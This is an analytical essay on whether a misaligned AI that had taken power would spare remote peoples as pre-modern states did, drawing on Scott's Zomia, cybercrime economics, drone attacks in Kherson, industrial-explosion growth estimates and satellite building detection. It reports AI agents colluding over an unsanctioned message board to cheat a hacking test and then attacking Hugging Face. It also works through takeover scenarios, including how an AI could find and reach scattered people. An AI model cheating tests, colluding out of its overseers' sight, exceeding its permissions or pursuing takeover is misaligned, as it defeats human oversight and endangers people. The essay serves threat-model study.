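# Would a capable misaligned AI leave remote people alone, as states once did?

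## Why did states leave some peoples alone?

For most of history, a large share of humanity lived outside the control of any state. Distance and rough country protected many of them, because a ruler would have spent more on reaching and holding them than they could have paid him. If an AI with its own goals took power over human affairs, would it leave remote people alone for the same reason, or did that protection depend on slow transport and bad roads?

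A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its makers and other people intended. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs without human consent. An indifferent AI places no intrinsic value on human survival or extinction, so whatever happened to people would be a by-product of things it did for other reasons. No AI takeover has happened, so we have only arguments about how an AI would treat remote people, but there is historical evidence, some of it good, about how states treated them.

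### The ruler's sum

The periphery is any region or population at or beyond the edge of what a ruling power controls. A ruler who looks at one place in it has three quantities to weigh. Revenue (*R*) is what he could take from the place in tax, labour, soldiers or goods. Security gain (*S*) is the harm he would avoid by controlling it, such as raids on his farmers. The cost of reach (*C*) is what he must spend to find the place, get there, act on it and keep hold of it. He leaves it alone as long as

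*R* + *S* < *C*

In an invented example, a village has fifty households that can each yield 1 unit of grain a year. A tax party's round trip costs 1 unit for every kilometre between the capital and the village. At 100 km, the ruler would spend 100 units to collect 50, so he ignores the village. His tax frontier lies at 50 km, where cost and yield match. If travel cost a hundredth as much, the trip would cost 1 unit, the ruler would clear 49, and the frontier would move out to 5,000 km. He would then tax the villagers, even though they were no richer or closer to the capital than before.

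The security term can make a village worth controlling even without a new road. If men from the village raid the ruler's farmers and cost him 60 units a year, control of the village is worth 110 to him, so he will spend 100 to get it. Nearby villages can have the same effect. If there are no raiders but two more villages of the same size lie 5 km and 10 km further along the track, one trip to all three costs 110 units and brings in 150. A ruler who ignored a single village at 100 km will tax all three, because the marginal cost (the extra cost of one more settlement once the party is on the road) is only 5 units.

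Ancient writers openly weighed the gains of conquest against its costs. The Greek geographer Strabo did so for Britain in the time of Augustus, in a passage that The Celtic Literature Collective reproduces in translation. He reckoned that Rome would need at least one legion and some cavalry to collect tribute from the island, and that the army would cost as much as the tribute brought in. Imposing tribute would also risk a war and force Rome to lower the duties it already collected on trade between Britain and Gaul.

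More than a century later, the historian Appian described ambassadors from poor peoples who came to Rome and offered themselves as subjects (*Appian, Preface 2*, in the introduction to his Roman history). He had seen some of them himself. The emperor turned them down because they would have been of no use to him, even though Rome could have ruled them without a fight.

But Appian also records that Rome kept some provinces on which it spent more than it received, because it thought giving them up dishonourable. He lists Britain among Rome's possessions, so Rome eventually occupied it despite Strabo's arithmetic. The inequality describes a strong motive, but rulers sometimes acted on other motives instead.

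### Oxen, hills and rain

The most developed account of how expensive it could be for states to reach remote peoples is *The Art of Not Being Governed*, by the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott (2009). The book is about Zomia, a recent name for the uplands that run from the Central Highlands of Vietnam to northeastern India, across parts of five Southeast Asian countries and four Chinese provinces. Scott includes all the land there above roughly 300 metres, an area of about 2.5 million square kilometres that is home to something like a hundred million people from minority groups. He argues that valley states could not afford to govern the hills, and that many hill peoples descend from runaways who, over two thousand years, fled there to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and war.

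States left some peoples alone partly because of what Scott calls the friction of terrain, the difficulty that slopes, swamps, forest and weather add to moving people or goods. A rice kingdom had to feed its court and army from nearby fields because grain travelled by ox cart, and a team of oxen eats the equivalent of its own cartload within 250 km on flat ground. If the oxen eat from the cart at a steady rate, including on the way home, the carter can deliver grain only to places within about 125 km. He could go further by grazing the team along the way, but then he had to choose his route for its grass. Scott's 250 km figure is a rule of thumb, and a generous one for hill country, where many tracks were too narrow for a cart.

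People on foot did better than carts, but only slightly on hilly ground. Most estimates give a walker about 24 km a day on flat, dry terrain. In January 1892, during the dry season, a British lieutenant named Ainslie led a hundred military policemen and a train of pack mules through the Shan states of eastern Burma. Scott calculates that they averaged barely 13 km a day. He also applied a standard formula for walking speed to the slopes around Mung Yang, a Shan town near the Chinese border, and found that a small state based there would control less than a third of the area it could control on level ground, assuming control shrinks in proportion to ease of travel. No one has measured this reduction, but it is hard to dispute that steep ground shrank the area a state could control.

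From about May to October, rain made the roads of mainland Southeast Asia impassable, and Scott guesses that a kingdom shrank to between a quarter and an eighth of its dry-season size. Colonial armies had the same trouble. When British-led troops were fighting for upper Burma in 1885, the rains forced them out of western Minbu, and by the end of August they held only a strip of the district along the river. An army could march into the hills in the dry months and burn houses and standing crops, but it could rarely stay.

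Navigable water had the opposite effect. One calculation that Scott cites puts the cost of shipping by sea in thirteenth-century Europe at 5 per cent of the cost by land. A port 300 km away over calm water could therefore be easier for a ruler to reach than a village 30 km away over a mountain range. The word "remote" can mislead because distance matters in the inequality only through its effect on cost.

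The economist Kenneth Boulding had already described the military side of this in general terms in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). A country is strongest at its home base and weakens as it operates further away, at a rate Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a kingdom can field 1,000 soldiers at home and loses the use of 5 for every kilometre it marches. It can use 500 at 100 km, and a hill people with 300 fighters can hold out anywhere beyond 140 km. The kingdom can improve its position by building a forward base, so that the distance is measured from a point closer to the target, or by losing the use of fewer soldiers per kilometre. If it loses only one for every 20 km, the same 300 fighters are safe only beyond 14,000 km.

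Boulding's gradient gives the distance at which a ruler can no longer win, but the ruler's sum often sets a shorter limit, because winning can stop being worthwhile long before it becomes impossible. Where two kingdoms' lines cross, neither may be able to enforce its orders, so some peoples owed part of their freedom to competition between their would-be rulers. Scott describes small states in such overlaps that paid tribute to two or three overlords at once, and hill chiefs who quietly sent missions to both sides while telling their own followers that they were independent.

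### What rulers wanted from the hills

The hills produced little that states could easily tax, which made the high costs of governing them harder to justify. Rice grows above ground and ripens all at once, so an official can estimate the crop in the field and arrive when it is ready. Hill farmers mostly grew mixed crops, including some roots hidden underground, on plots they cleared by burning and later abandoned. They also hunted and foraged. Scott calls such a landscape "fiscally sterile". It may have fed its inhabitants well, often with less work than irrigated rice required, but its surplus was scattered in small amounts across difficult country.

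People were also scarce. Southeast Asia had about 5.5 inhabitants per square kilometre in 1600, against roughly 35 in India and China, and a subject who disliked his taxes could walk away to empty land. (Jeffrey Herbst has made a related argument about Africa, where thinly spread populations made each person expensive to rule.) Southeast Asian rulers therefore fought more over people than territory. They marched captives home by the tens of thousands, resettled them around the capital, and in some kingdoms tattooed them to show who they belonged to.

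States did not always leave alone the peoples they did not govern. Valley kingdoms bought forest goods from the hills and also raided them for slaves. A village too poor and scattered to tax every year might still be worth a single raid, since a raid needs no garrison. Rome collected customs duties from Britain while declining to occupy the island, and Appian says that the emperors appointed kings for many nations they did not want to govern themselves. Rulers had a range of options between full rule and neglect that cost less than governing directly, and they could choose whichever was profitable.

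The threat to security varied just as much. Most ungoverned peoples threatened a state only with raids on its farms, but a few, like the Mongols, conquered states. Scott thinks the main danger in the long run was that any discontented subject could flee to the periphery. On that view, a king had reason to close off the hills even if he could never collect tax there, but for most of the period he lacked the means to do it.

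### Why Scott stops at 1945

Scott warns in his preface that his argument makes little sense for the period after the Second World War, and in his first chapter he sets the limit for Southeast Asia at about 1950. He gives three causes for the change. States acquired "distance-demolishing technologies" (railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft, helicopters and later information technology). They also found that they needed the periphery's natural resources, and they wanted to make the periphery secure and productive.

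These changes correspond to the three terms of the inequality. Roads and aircraft cut *C*. Oil, copper, uranium, timber and dam sites raised *R* in places that earlier rulers had considered worthless. Governments' wish to secure their borders, and to deal with border peoples whose loyalty they doubted, raised *S*. Scott does not write his argument as a formula, but every change he lists favoured state control. As the inequality would suggest, governments of all kinds then built roads to the frontier, registered people who had never appeared on a list, and moved settlers up from the plains until the newcomers outnumbered the hill peoples. One Vietnamese programme of the period was called the "Storm the Hills Campaign".

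The revenue that states sought from the periphery changed in kind as well as in size. Earlier states and slave traders had taken people from the periphery to places where someone could use their labour, whereas modern states wanted the land and its resources. Kings valued captives because they could plant rice or fight. A copper deposit is worth the same whether or not anyone lives above it, and the people who do may only be an obstacle to mining it.

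Remote places became much easier for states to reach, but reaching them still took effort. When the Chinese army entered Tibet in 1951, its advance force in Lhasa nearly starved within six months. Beijing sent 3,000 tons of rice by ship to Calcutta and then by mule over the mountains, and brought more food from Inner Mongolia with 26,000 camels, more than half of which died or were injured on the way. The Karen have long fought the Burmese government from the hills along the Thai border. The Burmese army now has helicopters and can attack in the wet season, but it took the last major Karen base on 10 January 1995, in the middle of the dry season, the traditional time for war. Scott doubts that states will ever completely absorb the last ungoverned places.

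### What the critics dispute

The historian Mandy Sadan (2010), who learned Jinghpaw, a language of the Kachin hills in northern Burma, accepts that people fled from the lowlands to the uplands, but objects that Scott treats this one experience as what defines hill society. Many peoples, especially in what is now Yunnan, may have cared very little about "the state" for much of their history. Their religions, languages and trading links varied too much, in her view, for avoiding the valleys to have been the main force behind them. She also describes the Singpho, close relatives of the Jinghpaw, who fit Scott's division between hills and valleys badly. In the 1820s they were living in the lowlands of Assam and keeping up forms of ancestor worship that scholars usually tie to upland farming. Some of their chiefs could read and write Assamese or Burmese, which is hard to reconcile with Scott's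 suggestion that hill peoples gave up writing to stay out of the state's records.

Delalande (2013), in *Zomia, Land Without State*, similarly complains that Scott explains nearly everything in the hills as a reaction to the state, from the choice of sweet potatoes to the structure of families, and so says little about what hill societies did for their own reasons. Delalande cites the historian Victor Lieberman, who pointed out that these communities had their own violence and were less equal than Scott often implies.

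I don't think these criticisms weaken the cost argument much. It would take evidence about transport to persuade me otherwise, and neither critic offers any.

Sadan even grants that the work on the friction of distance has useful elements. The dispute is over why people lived in the hills, but the inequality depends only on why rulers stayed out. A hill village was just as expensive to tax whether its people had fled the king or settled there for other reasons.

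Sadan's objection to the end date is stronger. She asks why Scott should set aside only the years after 1945, when earlier states already differed so widely from one another, and she notes that war and globalisation were disrupting the pattern he describes well before then. The British colonial army, for instance, recruited most eagerly among the groups who lived highest in the Kachin mountains. Scott partly concedes this, allowing that the change came earlier in some cases. The inequality gives no reason to expect a single date, because revenue, threat and cost of reach differed between valleys and ridges, so the balance would have shifted at different times in different places.

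### Could not, not worth it, would not

Three different reasons can lie behind the fact that a powerful state spared a people, and they fail under different conditions.

Sometimes a state left people alone because it could not reach them or could not stay. The British wanted the Minbu district but lost control of most of it because of the rains. This protection does not depend on what the ruler wants, and it lasts only until someone builds a road that survives the monsoon.

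Sometimes a state could have ruled a people but judged that it was not worth it, as with those whose ambassadors Appian saw in Rome. In these cases, easier travel can end the protection, but so can a find of copper or a series of raids. The people may have no warning, since they need not have done anything differently.

Sometimes a state holds back even though it could reach a people and would gain by doing so, as some governments now do when they forbid outsiders to approach isolated tribes. This restraint falls outside the inequality because it depends on the ruler giving some weight to the people themselves, or to a law or promise that protects them. It can end when the ruler changes, but not just because transport becomes cheaper.

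It is hard to tell from the historical record whether a state left a people alone because it could not reach them or because it did not want them, since both cases looked much the same from the capital. The distinction is important for an indifferent AI, which by definition gives human survival no weight. Concern for the people themselves could not hold it back, so unless it had some other reason to refrain, remote people would have to rely on being too hard to reach or not worth the trouble.

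## How cheaply could an AI reach everyone?

If an AI could reach one more person using almost no resources, it would need only a slight reason to do so, and remoteness would protect very few people. Whether it could use so few depends on what it has to send. Copying software and running machines both take resources, and machines used for this can't do other work at the same time. Any one of these three demands could shrink without the others shrinking.

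Copying software is nearly free once computers exist. An AI that needs another worker can load the same file onto another computer, whereas a king had to find, train and feed each new tax collector. Running a copy costs more than making it, because the copy needs a computer and electricity for as long as it runs.

Machines need energy, materials and upkeep. An aircraft sent to a distant valley burns fuel, wears out its parts and sometimes crashes, whether a person or an AI is flying it.

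The opportunity cost is what the same machines, energy or time would have produced in their best other use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visit to one settlement takes an aircraft ten hours. Planning the visit costs 1 unit in computing, and fuel and wear cost 40. In that time the aircraft could have carried parts to a new power station, for a net gain of 200. The visit therefore costs the AI 241 units, and computing is less than half of one per cent of that total. If the aircraft would otherwise have been idle, the visit would cost 41.

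These figures leave out what the AI spent on aircraft and power stations. Even if that spending were enormous, it wouldn't protect remote people once the AI had made it for other reasons, because the AI would then need to weigh only the extra cost of each further visit.

### Why most internet users escape harm

Internet crime gives real figures for the cost of reaching people. A criminal can send a message to anyone with a connection for a tiny fraction of a cent, yet most users seem to get through each year unharmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why. It argues that someone who attacks a million people at once has to make a profit over the whole million. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the dog's name for a million people would cost far more than the names are worth. Security experts, by contrast,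 often assume that an attacker will find whatever weak point a person has.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, wrote the attacker's condition as an inequality much like the ruler's:

*E*{*G*} − *C* > 0

Here *E*{*G*} is the average gain per target, counting the attempts that fail, and *C* is the cost per target, including the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. Herley then divided attacks by how their total cost grows with the number of targets, *N*. In a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost:

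*C*(2*N*) ≪ 2 · *C*(*N*)

In a non-scalable attack someone has to do some work on each target, so twice as many targets cost twice as much.

Tailoring a message to each person used to cost far more than sending the same one to everyone. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010), a set of slides on earlier work by Herley, uses the example of a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million e-mails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, each e-mail cost less than a thousandth of a cent. For the same money, a criminal who spent an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, could have reached 386 people. Tailoring the e-mails might have multiplied the yield by 4.5, but it would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each one.

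Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that an attacker who works on people individually needs to pick out the few who are worth much more than average. Everyone else was safe from individual attacks for roughly the same reason that a poor hill village was safe from tax collectors, which is that they had too little to justify the effort.

Picking out those few is itself expensive, as a calculation by Herley shows. If one person in a hundred is worth attacking, an attacker's clues might be right nine times out of ten when they point to somebody. If only one person in 100,000 is worth attacking, the same clues will be right less than once in a hundred times, and the wasted attempts can wipe out the profit. This part of the protection would not work against an AI that had some use for reaching everybody, because it would still have to find people but would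 not have to work out which of them were worth the trouble.

Other parts of Herley's argument also apply to an AI. He points out that if any attack cost nothing, criminals would run it against everyone all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. He also says that physical closeness does not scale, since getting near a million people costs far more than getting near one.

Thieves who got into a bank account still had to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves needed people who would accept stolen money and pass it on in a form that no bank could take back. A shortage of such people limited the trade far more than a shortage of passwords did, and stolen bank logins reportedly sold for less than a penny per dollar in the account. An AI might not want money, but it too would need more than control of someone's computer to get something done in the world.

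### What language models changed

Older automation could send one message to millions of people but could not tailor its approach to each of them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) change this. Attackers used to almost always have to choose between a crude attack on millions and a sustained effort against one rich target, such as a bank, because sustained effort took human labour.

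In their model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. The attacker must pay that cost once, however few people use the program. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers ignored programs with few users.

To test whether a language model could change this calculation, the researchers picked 200 small programs with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model read the code of all 200 for $270 and flagged 54 as possibly unsafe. The researchers checked those by hand and confirmed 19 flaws, three of them severe. This was $1.35 per program, about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per severe one, not counting the researchers' time.

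Carlini and colleagues thought this was still too expensive for a criminal. Companies with millions of users paid only about $500 on average for reports of similar flaws, and a flaw in a program that hardly anyone uses would be worth much less. But the researchers expected prices to keep falling. In another of their tests, a model did the job more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. If the $1.35 cost of checking a program fell by the same factor, it would be little more than a cent.

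They also measured the cost of examining individuals, using half a million old e-mails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional search tool scanned all the e-mails for $1.50. Cheap language models cost $60 to $100 and found about twice as many passwords. Only a more capable model could reliably work out from one man's whole correspondence that he was having an affair, and running it on everyone's mail would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. A person reading one e-mail a minute would have needed about 55 hours per employee.

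Switching to a new population also took little extra effort. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents, the conventional tool found less than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin as in English, while the language model's count changed by no more than 6 per cent. These languages all have many speakers and plenty of written text, which many remote peoples' languages lack. Still, a state used to need an interpreter for each new language it dealt with, and that cost has at least begun to fall.

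The prices and abilities in these experiments date from early 2025, when the researchers rated language models below expert humans at finding flaws. That rating quickly became outdated. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that by August 2026, models were so good at hacking that the US government had temporarily restricted exports of one of them.

But this evidence matters least for the people who live furthest from any state. Software has nothing to connect to when a family has no telephone, bank account or electronic records. An AI could draw up a separate plan for each of a million settlements with little effort, but it would then need machines or people to carry the plans out.

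### Hundreds of copies at once

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how many AI copies can already work together. OpenAI was running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, through a hacking test. Greenblatt (2026) summarises an investigation of the incident by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

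A criminal gang that wanted 700 hackers would have had to recruit and pay them. But the agents ran on computers OpenAI was already paying for, so we can learn little from the incident about what 700 copies would cost an AI that had to obtain its own hardware. The agents also converged on one company. An AI that wanted to deal with 700 villages would need 700 separate efforts, each ending in a physical action.

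### Drones over Kherson

The nearest physical counterpart to attending to individuals at little expense comes from the war in Ukraine. In *They are hunting us*, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) investigated drone attacks on civilians in and around the city of Kherson. It interviewed 91 people from the area and established where 124 published videos were filmed. It concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity.

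From July 2024, soldiers on the opposite bank flew small drones across the river and dropped explosives on people who were walking a dog, cycling or boarding a bus. They mostly used modified commercial drones, which could fly back and attack again. The Commission found such attacks in Kherson and 16 other places along more than 100 km of riverbank. The United Nations (2025) reported that the affected area stretched over more than 300 km by October 2025.

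Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. The Commission's next report, which drew on local authorities, put the toll across three regions since July 2024 at more than 200 killed and more than 2,000 injured, according to the Saudi Gazette.

The Commission documented victims but not prices, so the cost per person has to be inferred. Armies have not usually used a guided weapon against a single pedestrian, but Russian units did so daily for months, which suggests that each attempt was cheap for them. In Carlini's terms, they had both breadth and depth.

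Even if each attack is cheap, harming someone may be expensive because it can take many attacks. The governor of Kherson Province said in August 2024 that Russian troops had attacked the province with drones about 3,300 times in thirty days, killing seven people and injuring 112. That is about 28 attacks for every casualty and 470 for every death. The governor represents one side in the war, and his total may include attacks on soldiers or empty buildings, in which case there were fewer attempts on civilians for each civilian casualty.

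The Commission found that the campaign's main purpose was to terrorise the population, and that it suggested a policy of forcing people to leave, as thousands did. Channels linked to the military units posted videos of the attacks with threats of more, so a single drone could frighten a whole district. The soldiers therefore spent far less per person driven out than per person hit, and one can't conclude from the attacks that each victim was worth the price of one.

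The drones also needed a lot of human labour. Remote pilots watched live video from them, chose the targets and released the explosives. The Commission noted that the Russian authorities must have assigned people and equipment to the campaign. An AI that could fly the drones itself would save the pilots' time, but it would still need batteries, explosives, repairs, and somebody or something to load the aircraft. It would also need to launch them from nearby, because they had a short range. The Russian army held the far bank of the river, and the price of a drone does not include what it took to hold that ground.

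Kherson is a city just across the water from its attackers. Reaching a camp of twenty people in a forest 500 km from the nearest base would take larger aircraft and hours of flying, and all that effort would reach only twenty people. Mountains and mud hinder an aircraft much less than they did an ox cart, but distance still uses energy and machine time.

### Robots that build robots

Machines would become much cheaper for an AI if they could make more machines without human help. If robots did all the work, including mining and building factories, the economy could put its output into building more of itself. This would lead to industrial expansion, meaning rapid growth in AI-run factories, power plants and computing, at first on Earth.

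Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast such an economy could grow. He describes his method in *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel goes into making machinery and how much machinery goes into making steel. If labour were free, the tables would show roughly how long the whole system needs to produce a second copy of itself. From US data he gets about a year, and he maintains that the result holds under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, while one that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

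Others think growth could eventually be much faster. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss an industrial explosion in three phases. First, people do the physical work under AI direction. Next, autonomous replicators (robots and factories that make more robots and factories) take over. The last phase is atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines build things by placing individual atoms. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for output doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

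Expansion would lower an AI's cost of reaching a settlement in several ways. The AI would pay no wages to build a robot, or to produce the steel and electricity used to make it. The cost of a manufactured product also tends to fall by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. If the fall were 20 per cent, ten doublings would cut the cost to about a ninth of the original. An AI with many more machines could also spare some of them more easily.

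Present robot production is far from this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time across all kinds of robots at about three years. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about thirty times current output, which implies that manufacturers now make around 17,000 a year. Epoch expects suppliers to raise this limit over the coming years, but thinks output cannot grow much faster than it does now until new factories open.

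Even at the ceiling, a year's production would be one humanoid robot for every 16,000 people. Annual production would have to double fourteen times to reach one robot per person. That would take 42 years at today's average pace, 14 years at Binder's, and just over three months if output doubled every week. An AI would not need a robot for every person, but disagreement about the doubling time matters far more than disagreement about the starting point.

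Binder makes the large assumption that labour is free and estimates how fast the economy would then grow, so his estimate does not predict when robots will be able to do the labour. Epoch's figures do not show this either, because they count robots rather than the jobs that robots can finish unattended. A humanoid robot that needs a technician beside it adds to the production figures without making an AI less dependent on people.

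The input-output tables also may not hold at such speed. They describe an economy that grows by a few per cent a year and digs its ore from existing mines. Doubling the mines, ports and power lines within a year might take far more steel and machinery per unit of output than the tables imply, because builders would have to use worse sites and accept more waste. Binder does not think scarce raw materials are a hard barrier, and suggests a fast-growing economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. That would avoid some of the delay, though cheap equipment needs replacing sooner.

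Physical growth also has thermodynamic limits, which Binder accepts. They are probably little reassurance here, since an industry could grow a thousandfold without reaching them. The yearly estimate is at least based on measurements of real factories. Weekly doubling would be about fifty times faster, and no industry has grown nearly that fast.

### Early and late in a takeover

An AI at the start of a takeover would have the cheap software but few machines of its own. People would own most of the vehicles and maintain the power stations, and some of them would be trying to switch it off. If it sent a drone up a remote valley, it would have one fewer to guard a data centre. Diverting that drone could make the takeover fail, so the AI would probably give low priority to people who posed no threat.

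For an AI with a growing industry, the opportunity cost takes the form of delay. Suppose that it has *N* machines, that the number doubles every *T* years, and that it uses up *k* of them to reach every remote settlement. It needs some time to grow back to where it was:

delay = *T* × log₂(*N* / (*N* − *k*))

With an invented figure of 10,000 machines used up, and Binder's doubling time of one year, the results are as follows.

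| Machines the AI has | Share used up | Delay to its growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50% | 1 year |
| 1 million | 1% | about 5 days |
| 100 million | 0.01% | about 76 minutes |
| 10 billion | 0.0001% | about 45 seconds |

The job and the number of machines it takes are the same in every row, and only the size of the industry changes. The top row is probably too favourable to the AI, because an industry that small would still depend on human factories. If that industry doubled every three years, the delay would be three years. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly treats delay to industrial expansion as probably the main drawback of keeping people alive, for an AI that already holds effectively all power.

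People could be in more danger early on, when an AI would find it hardest to reach everyone. Redwood Research argues that a less powerful AI would be more likely to kill a large share of humanity, because it would have more trouble securing victory by other means. An AI that lacks the resources to deal with people one at a time has more reason to use indiscriminate methods. Remote people might die from these even if they weren't worth sending drones after.

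An AI with a mature industry would give up very little to reach even small, distant camps. Each trip would still use energy, some machines would not come back, and the last few people would be harder to reach than the average person. But hardly any of the difficulties that a rice kingdom faced in the hills would remain. The AI would have no reason to spend even the 45 seconds on a valley if it had nothing to gain there and nothing to fear from the people in it. If it was indifferent to them and did have something to gain, the difficulty of the journey would protect almost nobody.

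## Would being scattered and hard to find still protect people?

Easy travel only helps someone who knows where to go. Rulers in the past often didn't, and finding out could take more work than the trip itself. Before a king could tax a village, he had to send people to find it and count its households, and send them again if the villagers moved.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty hamlets lie somewhere in 10,000 km² of forest, and that a patrol can search 10 km² a day. It needs 1,000 days to cover the forest, or 50 days for each hamlet. Walking to a hamlet whose position the king already knew might take 4 days. Most of his cost goes on searching places where nobody lives:

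search cost per settlement = cost of searching 1 km² ÷ settlements per km²

If the same twenty hamlets lay in a forest twice the size, finding each one would take twice as much searching, even if no one was trying to hide. Scattered people therefore had some protection that did not depend on steep ground or distance from the capital.

Searching each square kilometre takes much less effort with automated sensing. A camera on an aircraft or satellite records empty and inhabited land alike, often for another purpose such as map-making, and software can search the pictures without a large staff. Once the pictures exist, searching the same land again takes little more than computing.

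### Swimming pools in France

A French tax programme gives an idea of what such a search costs across a whole country. French owners pay more property tax if they have a swimming pool, and many don't declare theirs. The national mapping agency photographs all of France from the air every three years, at a resolution of 25 cm per pixel. Since autumn 2021, the tax office (DGFiP) has used image-recognition software to outline the pools in these photographs. A computer then compares the outlines with owners' declarations, and an official checks each mismatch before anyone writes to the owner.

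The office found 20,356 untaxed pools in the first nine departments, according to DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*. These brought in about €9.8 million, or roughly €480 per pool, of which a little over €200 was annual tax and the rest was arrears.

According to a later report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the office then searched the rest of the mainland. By June 2023 it had contacted more than 120,000 owners and expected about €40 million in extra tax. The whole programme's budget is €35 million, or about €290 for each of those owners. Finding a pool costs less than that, because the budget also covers searching for other undeclared buildings and updating the land register's maps. Sending inspectors to every garden in France could hardly have made a profit when each pool they found would bring in €200 a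 year.

The programme saved a great deal of labour, but people still had to check the software's detections, more than 60 per cent of which were wrong. The software mistook farm tarpaulins and solar panels for pools, and it sometimes attributed a pool to a neighbour whose house was closer to it than the owner's. The tax office could have adjusted the software to make fewer of these mistakes, but it would then have missed more real pools, and the office preferred to have officials discard the false detections. If the same error rate held across the mainland, officials had to look at about 300,000 detections to find 120,000 owners. Their checks worked well, since more than 94 per cent of the owners contacted in the trial agreed that their pools were taxable. According to a deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale, a subcontractor in Madagascar did the bulk data processing.

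The number of pools the search missed is harder to estimate. The Connexion's *French tax office to use Google aerial photos to spot undeclared pools* reports that in an earlier trial in the town of Marmande, officials found that a third of the 800 pools they counted were undeclared. In the nine departments, the newly found pools made up only 5.7 per cent of the total taxed. Marmande may have had more evasion, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure how many pools the software missed.

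France searched its distant overseas departments for undeclared swimming pools last, at the end of 2024. This was partly because it lacked recent aerial photographs of them and partly because many buildings there have blue roofs, which the software had to be trained not to count as pools. The national audit court complained that a taxpayer's chance of being checked depended on where they lived, according to The Connexion's *France's way of tracking undeclared pools is unfair, says report*.

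### Roofs from orbit

A swimming pool is easy to find in photographs because it doesn't move, it is usually bright blue, and the tax office can compare the photographs with a register that already lists its owner. Many remote people appear in no register, so a search for them would have to start from the photographs alone.

Google Research's *Open Buildings* dataset, made in this way, contains the outlines of 1.8 billion buildings across 58 million km² of Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, nearly two-fifths of the Earth's land. Source Cooperative's *Google-Microsoft-OSM Open Buildings* combines it with two similar collections, for a total of 2.7 billion outlines.

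Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues (2021), in *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery*, explain how they made the first version, which covered Africa. People outlined 1.75 million buildings in about 100,000 satellite images with a resolution of 50 cm. The software learned from these outlines to estimate how likely each pixel was to belong to a building, and then joined neighbouring building pixels into outlines.

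To get more training material, the researchers sampled another 100 million images, each covering a square of ground 320 m across. More than 90 per cent showed no buildings, and the researchers used the software to filter out most of these. A person spending five seconds on each image would have needed about seventy working years. The king's patrol spent 50 days per hamlet on the same work, and computers can now do nearly all of it.

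The dataset's error rate depends on how strict the user chooses to be. Google Research gives every outline a confidence score and lists the scores above which it estimates that 80, 85 or 90 per cent of outlines are real buildings. At the 80 per cent level, about one outline in five is something else, such as a rock or a clump of vegetation. Requiring a higher score removes more of these errors but also more real buildings.

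The errors are probably worse in nearly empty country, which matters most here. Sirko and colleagues tested the software mainly on 47 regions, picked because random locations would have been mostly empty. The test images each covered a square only 300 m across and contained 42 buildings on average. Where buildings are rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms, for the same reason that Herley's criminals wasted their efforts when good victims were rare. Suppose the detector never misses a hut and wrongly flags only one empty image in a thousand. If a hundred images in a million contained a hut, it would flag about 1,100 images, and about 1,000 of those would contain no hut. An AI could take a second, closer picture of each flagged place before it sent a machine, so false alarms would add work to the search without making it impossible.

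Missed huts are a more serious obstacle. A hut 3 m wide spans only six pixels in an image with 50 cm pixels, which is close to the limit of what the image can show. Round thatched roofs look much like trees, and houses made of local earth or stone blend into a desert. Sirko and colleagues told the people who labelled the images to look for paths, clearings and shadows when unsure whether something was a roof. These clues could also reveal people whose houses are well hidden, since daily walks to a stream can still wear a visible path.

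Some buildings are missing from the dataset because cloud covered the area, or because the latest image was several years old or unavailable. Google Research also left out conflict zones and other sensitive areas to protect the people living there. That omission depends entirely on the restraint of the dataset's makers, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to preserve it.

### Leaves, water and people who move

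Forest canopy hides people from ordinary cameras, but farming can give them away because it usually requires a clearing. The anthropologist Robert Walker and colleagues have used satellite images to study isolated villages in the Amazon, where roofs and gardens stand out against the forest. The same method would easily miss a family that lives by hunting and gathering and sleeps in small shelters under the trees.

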